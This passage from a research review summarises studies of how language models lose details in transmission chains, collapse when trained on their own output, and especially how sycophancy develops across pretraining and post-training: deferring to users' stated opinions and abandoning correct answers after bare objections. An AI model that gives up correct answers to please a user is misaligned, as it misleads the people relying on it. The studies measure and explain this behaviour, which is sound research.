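The news article described a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Two-thirds of the details disappeared, most within 20 steps, and the text then remained fairly stable. The name of the city survived in every chain. The quotes, hedges and survey percentages mostly disappeared within the first few steps. A reader at the end of the chain would probably not have learned that one councillor had called the timeline unrealistic and warned about the budget.

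These losses matter for selective trust. A reader can discount a claim from a councillor who voted against the plan, or one that the speaker hedged, only if the message still includes the name or the hedge. So even if every model in a chain gave more weight to reliable sources, the later models might not have the information to identify them. The exact ranking of details is less certain, because some categories had only one example in one article, such as "Riverside" for place names.

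Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that tentative claims may become firm when hedges disappear, but their second experiment shows that chains can also make firm claims more tentative. They wrote ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The tentative versions became more assertive, the most confident ones became less so, and all ten ended at around 4.4 out of 10. This is consistent with convergence on the model's prior, which here would favor moderate confidence.

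The privacy text at first attributed each view to people, with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". Over the chain, it became an analytical framework with lists and principles. The count of surviving viewpoints is probably a little too low, because a viewpoint counted only if the text contained at least two of its keywords, and a good paraphrase might not. But the later texts clearly drop the attribution, which again leaves out the people whose views a reader might want to weigh.

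Another experiment combined four arguments about whether to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes. Ghafouri and Ferrara expected people to find the arguments about housing costs and neighbourhood character strong, and those about the environment and local democracy weak. A second set of arguments concerned a controversial speaker at a university. After 100 steps, the texts contained 25% of the key terms from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weak ones. They retained arguments for and against each proposal equally well overall. But when each text started with only one argument, the strong ones had almost no advantage.

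Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain filters for quality, but familiarity would explain the result just as well. The strong arguments are the ones people spontaneously raise in such debates, so they are also the ones to which a model would assign the highest probability in a summary. Testing arguments that are convincing but rare would distinguish the two explanations.

Emotional intensity also faded. Five posts announced the same career change in tones from flat to hysterical. The most intense post's rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. The second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below the moderate post, which ended at 3.17. There was only one post at each level, so this unexpected order may come from particular phrases rather than intensity. Ghafouri and Ferrara note that in human communication, emotional content tends to spread better than neutral content,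 so a model imitating people who share exciting news should have kept more of the excitement. The model seems instead to have written the kind of briefing the instruction suggests, as one would expect of an assistant trained to relay information soberly.

### Chains that change the weights

In all of these experiments, the models' weights stayed the same and only the text changed. Guo and colleagues instead trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Earlier work had found that models trained on their own output lose variety and drift towards repetitive text, a process researchers call model collapse. Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether theories of how languages change could predict what disappears first.

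They began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text and two base models, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained a model on the passages, had it write 50,000 new ones, trained the next generation on those, and repeated this for ten generations. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original base model so that every learner had the same prior, as the theorem requires. In one version, they kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover and summarise the content. The table shows results for LLaMA-2.

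| Measure | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, best passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular word forms, English | 62% | 69% | 87% | 71% |
| Regular word forms, German | 48% | 53% | 70% | 55% |
| Regular word forms, Turkish | 71% | 77% | 91% | 79% |
| Match between sentence form and meaning | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The models regularised irregular verbs much as people do. Rare verbs changed first. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The relationship between a form's frequency and how quickly it disappeared closely matched published human data ($R^2$ = 0.94). Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context also disappeared sooner than plain statements.

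The last row measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, as "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" do. Guo and colleagues consider the rise and fall of this measure their most important result. Ordinary model collapse should only make it fall, whereas their theory predicts that learning first makes language more systematic, but the structure then breaks down because no one needs the language to communicate. Keeping the best 70% of the passages prevented the decline and keeping a random 70% did not, so the choice of passages mattered, not just the smaller number of them.

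The initial rise is less certain than the later fall. It could have come from cleaning up messy human text, so the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already perfectly regular. The measure then rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. Such a small rise is weak evidence for the claim that the theory alone predicts the pattern.

The experiment also departs from the theorem's assumptions. The software sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favored likely words, and excluded the least probable ones, so some rare forms disappeared before the next generation could learn them. This probably explains part of the loss, although the same rise and fall occurred at a temperature of 1, only later. Guo and colleagues call the link to the theory a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

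The models here are trained on the previous generation's output, but no passage is attributed to a speaker whom the model might trust more or less. The base models had also been trained on an enormous amount of human text. Their preference for regular forms could therefore come from that text, in which most verbs appear more often in regular forms than irregular ones, or from the way neural networks learn. The close match with human data is consistent with both explanations.

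### Handing on what one has worked out

People also pass on knowledge they have gained by trial and error, so each participant can check the predecessor's account. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one, two of the four lamps on the screen show how the player must set two dials. The player must also press two buttons in the right order before time runs out, and the screen explains none of this. A short description of the rules is enough to win almost every time. Without it, the weakest of the six models in the study won fewer than 1% of its games.

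Liu had a single agent play a game eight times, remembering everything, and compared it with a chain of eight agents that each played once. Each agent left a note of at most 300 characters for the next, which faced the same rules with a different starting layout. All six models learned less in the chain. Its eighth player did about as well as the single agent had done after two and a half to four games. The chain failed to pass on between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what the single agent had gained.

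Further conditions show where the knowledge was lost. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average score out of 5 in the later games of the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| What the next player receives | What the writer of the note can see | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A note of 300 characters | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of 300 characters | The full record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
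| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier games | No note | 4.24 |

Replacing the player therefore did not reduce performance as long as the new one received the full record. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. Choosing the ten worst worlds exaggerates the effect, but the effect also appeared across all 56, where access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points the chain had lost. Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only after several games. A player who has not yet understood an observation leaves it out of the note, so the next player cannot combine it with new observations.

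The notes also show how much the models relied on their predecessors. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a fact about the rules correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time. When a note got a fact wrong, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. For Astra, these figures were 87%, 49% and 20%. The models therefore used their own experience to filter what they inherited, but they passed on about half or more of the errors. This is not clear evidence that they trusted their predecessors too much, because an error may survive if one game gave the player no chance to notice it.

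Liu modelled the study on an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which each person in a chain of eight had two lives to try a new video game and then wrote advice for the next person. Those chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, but none of the models did. The comparison is not yet fair, because Liu's players had one life instead of two, many of the rules took more than one game to discover, and the layout always changed, so the next player could not reuse a successful route. People can also play Liu's games through a graphical version with the same screens, so a direct comparison is possible.

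## Measurements at successive stages of training

Testing successive checkpoints can narrow down which part of training leads a model to adopt a physician's wrong answer or repeat a predecessor's mistake. The tests show whether the tendency was present before post-training, which the finished model's behaviour does not reveal.

Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example dialogues. Preference optimisation then uses pairs of replies to the same request to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

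Early measurements conflicted. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user gave a short autobiography and then asked a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the view such a user would hold, and training on human feedback did not increase or remove this tendency. A year later the blogger nostalgebraist put the AI research questions to OpenAI's base models and found little or no such tendency, although it was clear in OpenAI's later instruction-trained models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this discrepancy to how researchers measure the behaviour.

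### Separating influence from certainty

Most studies count how often a model changes its answer, which depends both on how strongly a claim influences the model and on how strongly the model favored its original answer. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one extra line, such as "I think the answer is B," and recorded the probability the models assigned to each answer letter.

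Suppose a model answers A when it sees the question alone. Its lead is the log-odds of A over B, and the push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead:

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)} - \log\frac{p_s(A)}{p_s(B)}.$$

$p_0$ is the model's probability without the claim, and $p_s$ is its probability with the claim. A flip occurs when B becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the lead. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

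| | Lead without the claim | Push | Lead with the claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | Changes to B |
| Post-trained model | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Stays at A |

The claim influences the model twice as much after post-training, but a researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had eliminated its deference.

The push also has a sensible size. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability $r$, and its errors fall evenly on the other three. By Bayes' rule, its claim should then produce a push of

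$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

The push should be 0 for a source that is only guessing, 2 for one that is right 71% of the time, 4 for one that is right 95% of the time, and −1.85 for one that is right only 5% of the time.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and the versions trained from it. The lineages were OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and all the models had seven or eight billion parameters. (Tülu 3 and Meta's own Llama assistant share a base model.) Post-training made the models much more certain of their answers, with leads between two and twenty times as large, but accuracy hardly changed on most of the questions. On MMLU, for example, OLMo-2 went from 56% to 57%, and Mistral stayed at 58%. A large lead makes an answer harder to change, so a model resists corrections as well as bad suggestions.

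Within each checkpoint, the push differed by at most a factor of two or three between the questions with the smallest and largest leads, while the leads differed far more. How often a model flipped therefore depended mostly on how certain it had been. This may also be why Zhu and colleagues found that base models conformed to majorities more than their post-trained versions did. The base models could have had smaller leads without giving the majority any more weight.

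### Deference in base models

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already responded to some claims more than others. The researchers chose ten pairs of claims to compare, such as a professor's statement against one by a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They then checked whether the same claim in each pair had the larger effect in both a base model and the released assistant trained from it. Across five base-assistant pairs and four sets of questions, it did in 196 of 200 cases.

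This is good evidence that post-training mostly preserves an existing order, but much of that order has little to do with whom to trust. Three of the ten comparisons test only whether a claim sways models more than a sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it. Two test whether a user who sounds sure sways them more than one who hedges, and two test whether "said" sways them more than "insisted". Only the comparison between the professor and the unreliable stranger directly contrasts a credible source with a discredited one.

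The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse any answer, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. A large part of what looks like deference is therefore the effect of seeing the letter. In the base models, a professor's statement or a first-person opinion had an effect about one unit larger than a bare mention, while the unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as a mention.

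If the effects of the letter and the source are additive, one extra unit is appropriate for a source that is right about 48% of the time. Most professors who specialise in a topic should do better than that on questions with four options, so the base models probably gave experts too little weight. In three lineages, post-training raised the professor's advantage over a mention to between two and four units, which would be appropriate for a source that is right 71% to 95% of the time. In the two lineages that start from Llama 3.1's base model, the advantage stayed roughly the same.

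The models did worse with unreliable sources. Even when the speaker was nearly always wrong, no claim pushed any of the 13 checkpoints away from the option it named. Gemma and Qwen models that learned a predictor's exact hit rate made the same error. But post-training made the unreliable stranger's claim less influential than a bare mention of the option. Yao and colleagues found no consistent discount of this kind in base models of up to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5's assistants, the discount grew from 0.2 units at seven billion parameters to around 4 units at 14 billion and above. Pretraining alone thus led these models to give some extra weight to professors' claims, but they discounted a bad informant's claims, as preschoolers do to some degree, only after post-training.

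It is also unclear whose opinion a base model follows when a prompt begins "I think the answer is B." A plain document has no user or assistant, so the "I" could be the person about to write the answer, and a writer who has just said B will probably write B. To check this, the researchers labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" for the OLMo-2 base model. The professor's opinion still influenced the model more than an anonymous suggestion did, but the first-person opinion, which had been more influential than the professor's without labels, became less influential than it. So the first-person result partly reflects consistency within a document, while the professor's influence is better evidence of a bias learned from text. The larger base models also shifted weight from the first-person speaker toward the professor.

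Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reach a very different conclusion about base models. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, examples with wrong labels and a fake earlier reply by the assistant. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the cue's answer with it.

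| Model | Flips in the base model | Flips in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts, so a base model that answers few questions correctly in an assistant's prompt format has fewer chances to flip. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gupta and colleagues also report that OLMo-2 flipped on 5.3% of its correct answers as a base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

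Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-trained models generally flipped less than their base models when a claim came before the question. The two studies therefore disagree about the models' behavior as well as how to describe it. The choice of cues probably explains much of the difference. Only one of Gupta and colleagues' seven cues is a user's opinion. A fake earlier reply should have far more influence on a model trained to continue as a consistent assistant. OLMo-2's assistant followed such replies about 99% of the time.

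Gupta and colleagues narrowed the disagreement further by testing whether a base model's internal vectors could distinguish prompts where its assistant version gave in to a cue from prompts where it resisted. They ran the same test without the cue as a control, because the assistant might simply have given in on harder questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding a suggested answer improved the separation by 0.17, compared with an average of 0.03 for five other cues. The base models' vectors reflected the suggested answer, even though most of these models rarely acted on it.

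The exception, Qwen2.5's base model, may not show what a model learns from human text alone, because its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this caused the flips, but it is a reason to be careful about describing any recent base model as "trained on what people wrote".

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates certainty from influence in the same way for 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning mainly increased the lead of the true answer, which agrees with Yao and colleagues. It could make small models easier to sway, but it usually made large ones harder to sway. Larger base models had a larger lead but also responded slightly more to pressure. In instruction-tuned models, the lead grew faster with size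 and the response to pressure shrank.

Across all 56 models, an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer caused a flip in 55% of cases, a random person's testimonial in 46% and a majority opinion in 21%. A preference for majorities would have made the majority opinion more effective than the testimonial, although the wording of the three prompts may also have mattered. Users who stated their occupation or offered a reward without naming an answer caused flips in under 1% of cases. De Marez and colleagues infer that flips depend on an answer being endorsed. However, none of their controls mentioned an option without endorsing it, so they cannot separate the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of mentioning it.

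### Giving up an answer after an objection

An assistant may also capitulate, meaning that it abandons an answer it has already given. Yao and colleagues let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply gave no reason and offered no other answer. They divided the questions into fifths by the model's lead so they could compare models at similar levels of certainty.

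The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. When answers were split into fifths by the model's certainty, these models gave up almost none of their correct answers in the most certain fifth and at most 20% in each of the others, except for Qwen2.5 in its two least certain fifths. OLMo-2's base model could not be tested because it stopped answering with a letter. The released assistants gave up more than half of their correct answers in the least certain fifth and between 6% and 52% in the most certain. Each post-trained checkpoint capitulated more often than its base model at every level of certainty.

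Capitulation already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo-2. Fine-tuning on example replies involves no human approval of the model's own answers, so such approval cannot be the only cause. The example dialogues are another plausible cause. If the assistants in them usually accept corrections and apologise, a model could learn to treat an objection as a sign that it has made a mistake.

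An objection that named an alternative had a much larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B," post-trained models switched to B in 61% to 100% of cases. The same sentence moved them in only 12% to 52% of cases when it came before the question. OLMo-2's assistant switched on every question in the fifth it was most certain about. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a reasoner who treated the user's opinion as evidence would rarely give up a nearly certain answer. Qwen2.5's assistant was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of its most certain answers.

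The base models differed more from each other when the objection proposed another answer. Mistral's base model kept the answers it was most certain of, but Llama 3.1's switched to the proposed answer about half the time, no matter how strongly it had favored its original one. The evidence that post-training creates capitulation is therefore much stronger for bare objections than for objections that propose another answer.

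Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found a similar division inside three post-trained models. They ran each model on the same question with and without a user's wrong opinion. They then copied the internal vector at the end of the prompt from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to help around layer 12, but the model selected its answer only from layer 17 onward. The opinion had thus entered the model's processing before the model settled on an answer.

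A small group of attention heads in Llama's earlier layers carried the user's opinion, and switching them off removed most of the agreement with it while hardly affecting accuracy on questions asked without an opinion. The same heads were active when the user proposed a different answer in a second turn, and when the user described an answer without using any of its words. The latter shows that the heads do more than register a repeated letter. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. This supports Yao and colleagues' claim that deferring to a stated opinion and giving in to a bare objection are separate behaviours. Chen and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show when either behaviour develops.

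*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank et al., 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer across 11 kinds of objection, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." For OLMo-3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference optimisation, and stayed about the same through reinforcement learning.

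The preference data contained no examples of an assistant wrongly giving in. Only 4% had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. But for about half of the data, the developers always took the preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model capitulated 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a capitulation rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

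Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the teachers' capitulation rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models capitulated, where $s_C$ is the rate for the teacher that wrote the preferred replies and $s_R$ is the rate for the teacher that wrote the rejected ones. Training only on the preferred replies had less than half the effect of training on both. They conclude that the trained model learns the difference between its teachers from slight traces of it in thousands of replies on other subjects.

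The teacher that capitulated more was often also larger and more capable, so the trained models may partly have picked up other traits that go with size. Either way, much of the capitulation in OLMo-3 came from imitating another assistant's manner, though the data contained almost none of the objections that reveal it. This is very different from the usual explanation, that human raters reward flattery, and from how a child learns to get along with people. Tülu 3 capitulated slightly less after its official preference stage than before it. When Blank and colleagues replaced the replies used in that stage with ones from the two Qwen models, it capitulated more than twice as often as before the stage.

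### Yielding before post-training

In the largest study of training stages, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found that models yield to users much earlier. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them saved during pretraining. Most of their questions were short moral accounts. In one, the narrator put peanuts instead of chocolate chips into cookies for a friend "because he is deathly allergic to nuts". For each account, the researchers asked the assistant whether the act was wrong or acceptable and wrote its first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then stated an opinion, objected without naming a verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

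The neutral remark is needed because an early checkpoint may contradict the first verdict even when nobody has objected. To measure yielding to an opposing opinion, Huang and Cai subtract the rate of change after the neutral remark from the rate after the opinion:

$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\bigl[\text{flip}(v,\text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(v,\text{neutral})\bigr].$$

The sum runs over the two planted verdicts $v$. Most lineages already showed yielding before post-training. $S_{\text{op}}$ typically changed by 0.11 from base model to released assistant, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

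In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose sharply early in mid-training, a stage of pretraining that follows the main stage and uses a selected mixture of data that includes instructions and answers. $S_{\text{op}}$ rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training. The approximate values in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Chance that the model reverses the planted verdict | End of main pretraining | 2,000 steps into mid-training |
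|---|---|---|
| After a neutral remark | 0.46 | about 0.32 |
| After an opposing opinion | about 0.70 | about 0.91 |
| Difference ($S_{\text{op}}$) | 0.24 | 0.59 |

At the end of main pretraining, the planted verdict had little effect on the model, which reversed it almost half the time after a neutral remark. Mid-training made the model more likely to keep the verdict when nobody objected and more likely to drop it when the user disagreed. About two-fifths of the rise in $S_{\text{op}}$ came from the first change. The model was learning how to take part in a conversation, which includes keeping track of what the assistant has said and responding to the user.

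Yielding to bare objections also rose, from −0.03 to 0.17, but about 2,000 steps later. Deference to an opinion stated in a single message, when the model had given no earlier verdict, was about 0.33 before the instruction data entered and stayed there. In this respect, Huang and Cai's results agree with those of Yao and colleagues. Ordinary pretraining had already produced deference to a claim in the prompt, while models gave way more in conversation once the data included conversations with an assistant-like speaker.

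The two studies still disagree about base models, because Huang and Cai find substantial capitulation in many of them. One reason is the type of question. Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so a model may favor one verdict only slightly at first and change it easily. For OLMo-3 7B's base model, $S_{\text{op}}$ was 0.54 on the moral accounts and 0.39 on factual claims. But the results for factual claims show a larger difference between lineages.

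| Base model | $S_{\text{op}}$ in the base model | $S_{\text{op}}$ in assistants trained from it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.39 | 0.50 (Instruct), 0.68 (Think) |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.35 | 0.29 (Instruct), 0.33 (Think) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.12 (Tülu 3), 0.22 (Meta), 0.25 (Hermes 3) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | 0.13 (Tülu 3), 0.09 (Meta), 0.16 (Hermes 3) |

Llama 3.1 8B is the only one of these base models that Yao and colleagues also tested in conversation. Huang and Cai found that it yielded very little on factual claims and that every assistant trained from it yielded more. If Yao and colleagues had tested OLMo-3 instead, they might well have found a base model that capitulates.

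The studies also differ in the answer the model starts from. Yao and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so its answer always started with a positive lead. Huang and Cai planted each verdict regardless of what the model would have said, and a model may readily drop a verdict it never favoured. (The model receives the same text whether it wrote an answer or a researcher inserted it, so the only difference is whether it would have chosen that answer.) The neutral remark corrects for some of this. This is also less of a concern because the models moved toward the user's side about equally far whether the planted verdict was correct or not. For factual claims, OLMo-3 7B Instruct moved 0.42 after a correct verdict and 0.38 after an incorrect one.

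Base models may sometimes appear to capitulate when they would have changed their answer anyway. In Yao and colleagues' conversations, Llama 3.1 8B's base model switched to a named alternative about half the time, however certain it had been, but the study did not subtract changes that would have happened anyway. Huang and Cai's test used a neutral remark to subtract them, and the same base model's $S_{\text{op}}$ on factual claims was only 0.06, or 0.13 in a chat format.

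Assistant-style data in pretraining is the most important complication for the larger question, because it makes a model's behaviour before post-training a poor measure of what the model learned from human text. If a developer moves a million example dialogues from post-training into the last part of pretraining, the base model will show behaviour that it would otherwise have acquired later. But such data cannot fully explain the yielding. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, also had instruction-style sources in its pretraining data, and its $S_{\text{op}}$ was only 0.10 before supervised fine-tuning and 0.27 after it. K2-Horizon 3.7B, by contrast, yielded from its first available checkpoint. Huang and Cai point out that the data, the training objective and the length of training all change together, so they can say when yielding rises but not which of these factors causes it.

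Two other studies followed pretraining closely. Huang and Cai describe an anonymous paper, *Learning to be fooled*, in which a suggested answer began to influence OLMo-2 within a few billion tokens, a tiny fraction of its pretraining. An effect that early could easily be copying rather than trust. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in OLMo-3's internal vectors that make its text express character traits, including sycophancy. They appeared early in pretraining, remained stable and could still steer the post-trained model. This shows that a model learns early to simulate a flatterer, but it could have that ability without ever flattering anyone unprompted.

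### Which questions a model yields on

If post-training only strengthened or weakened a tendency the base model already had, the base model and the assistant trained from it should tend to yield to pressure on the same questions. Huang and Cai tested this by predicting the released model's reactions to pressure from an earlier checkpoint's reactions on the same questions. After accounting for how the earlier checkpoint answered without pressure, they measured how much of the remaining prediction error its reactions to pressure removed.

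For the six assistants compared in detail, the base models removed at most 15% of this error on moral accounts. The checkpoint after each assistant's own preference optimisation removed 85% to 98%, while another assistant trained from the same base removed at most 44%. With the peanut cookies, for instance, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of dropping the planted verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's assistant, which shares its Llama 3.1 base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

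Even neighbouring pretraining checkpoints usually had little in common in where they yielded to pressure, so most base models had no stable pattern to pass on. Pretraining can therefore set the average amount of yielding, while post-training largely determines where a model yields. Assistants trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without example dialogues, kept more of its pattern. For five of these assistants, when Huang and Cai considered all kinds of pressure together, using the base model's pattern to predict the assistant's removed between 33% and 94% of the error.

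This result counts against the idea that a model inherits detailed human-like habits of yielding from text and that post-training merely reveals them. It is compatible with models inheriting a more general tendency, such as giving some weight to whatever another speaker claims. The questions were all in English and had two possible verdicts, so they could not show whether a pattern would also appear at a coarser level, such as yielding more to doctors on medical questions than on legal ones.

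### Whether training absorbs more from reliable sources

All these measurements concern claims in the current prompt. Selective trust would last only if a reliable source's claims changed the weights, or the answers that depend on the weights, more than other sources' claims did.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of famous people with random strings and wrote short definitions stating whom each string stood for. They tagged each definition with one of two meaningless strings. In the first phase of fine-tuning, they trained the model on these definitions along with questions and answers about the people. Definitions with one tag agreed with the answers and definitions with the other did not, so the model could learn that one tag marked useful information.

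In the second phase, the model trained on definitions of new strings, again with both tags but without any questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it about the new strings without showing the definitions. The model made more use of the definitions that had carried the reliable tag, although the second phase gave no new evidence about which tag was reliable. They found the effect in pretrained models, in models trained from scratch and in a task with images. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models and with smaller training batches.

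This could happen in two ways. The first phase may have changed the weights so that training on text with the reliable tag has more effect on later answers. Or the model may store both kinds of definition, each with its tag, and use only the reliable kind when it answers. Psychologists face a similar difficulty with a child who repeats only the trustworthy speaker's claims, since the child may still remember what the other speaker said. The difference may not matter much for a model's ordinary behaviour, but it would if a later prompt could bring back the unreliable definitions.

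Real text offers something similar to the first phase. Claims from a careful reference work will usually agree with the rest of what a model reads, while claims from a site full of hoaxes will often conflict with it. The name, style and layout of each source could serve as the tag. Pretraining on human text could therefore produce lasting selective trust without an inborn preference for accurate informants or a reward for agreeing with anyone. The experiment shows that gradient training can do this with clean, artificial tags. It does not establish how strong the effect is in ordinary pretraining, where sources are mixed and a single outlet is right about some subjects and wrong about others.

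Allen-Zhu and Li found a related effect in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). They trained models on artificial facts mixed with junk, and labelled the useful documents with a domain name such as wikipedia.org. The models stored far more of the useful facts when the labels were present, and learned which domains to prioritize without being told. This is selective learning by source, although a model can store what a source says without treating it as true.

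In both experiments, models benefit from attending to the source because it predicts something useful. The experiments therefore support the idea that selective trust can arise from the ordinary use of evidence. Neither experiment tests prestige, which would require sources that are equally accurate but differ in standing.

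## Comparisons of what models say about a bias with what they do

A language model could learn to describe prestige bias without being especially prone to it, as a psychology student can, because its training text contains many descriptions of such biases. Researchers can test for this by comparing what a model says about a bias with the choices it makes. If the model has only learned to describe the bias, it should show the bias when asked about it, but not when it has a real choice to make or when the test is disguised. A model that has acquired the bias should show it in its choices, whatever it says.

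The distinction between saying and doing is less sharp for a language model than for a person, because the model produces text in both cases. It responds to a $100 bet in a prompt by writing one word, and no money changes hands. The only difference is whether the prompt contains a question about the bias or a task whose answer the bias could influence.

Models can also reproduce a bias when they predict what other people will choose. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make classic decisions in a conversation with a chatbot. The wording of the options and the description of one as the status quo both influenced people's choices. Some of these effects grew after a mentally demanding conversation. Given each person's demographic details and transcript, models predicted choices with the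 same pattern of biases. The GPT-4 family did this better than GPT-5. These predictions are weak evidence of how the models would choose for themselves.

Models' descriptions of themselves are not much more informative. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models personality questionnaires and then several tasks. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a conflicting opinion from the user. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often they switched to the user's opinion. Across all traits and tasks, only about 24% of the links between questionnaire and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, which is about chance level. The largest Qwen model did better, with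 82% of its links in the expected direction.

### Trusting experts but betting on algorithms

People often trust an algorithm less than a human expert, even when the algorithm is more accurate. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight models from 2024 for this bias. In the first experiment, each model rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease and recommending music. All eight trusted the human more on average, by 5 to 31 points. Five did so on every task, whereas people in the original study favoured the human on 77% of tasks.

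The second experiment used six of these tasks and added a track record. For heart disease, the prompt listed ten past cases with a cardiologist's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them for the next case. The human had the better record in half of the trials, so an unbiased model would have bet on each equally often. The models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time for predicting students' performance and 69.6% for predicting reoffending. For heart disease, they bet on it 52.8% of the time and on the cardiologist 34.6%. They showed no consistent preference when both predictors were algorithms with arbitrary names, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the preference for algorithms.

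Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models. The table shows approximate chances of betting on the better predictor, calculated from their regression results.

| Models | When the human had the better record | When the algorithm had the better record |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
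| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

Even a high opinion of algorithms could hardly justify the smaller 2024 models' bets on the algorithm. Suppose a model expects algorithms to be right 80% of the time and cardiologists 60%, and gives each expectation the same weight as ten observed predictions. After seeing ten predictions from each, it should expect 75% accuracy from a cardiologist who got nine right and 65% from an algorithm that got five right. It should expect more from the algorithm only if it gives each expectation the weight of more than 20 predictions, twice the number the prompt shows for each.

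The 2024 results fit the idea that these models had learned to describe distrust of algorithms without acquiring it. People show the bias in both ratings and bets. Bo and colleagues based their betting test on an experiment in which people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But the models' bets also showed a bias in the opposite direction, toward algorithms, that did not appear in their ratings.

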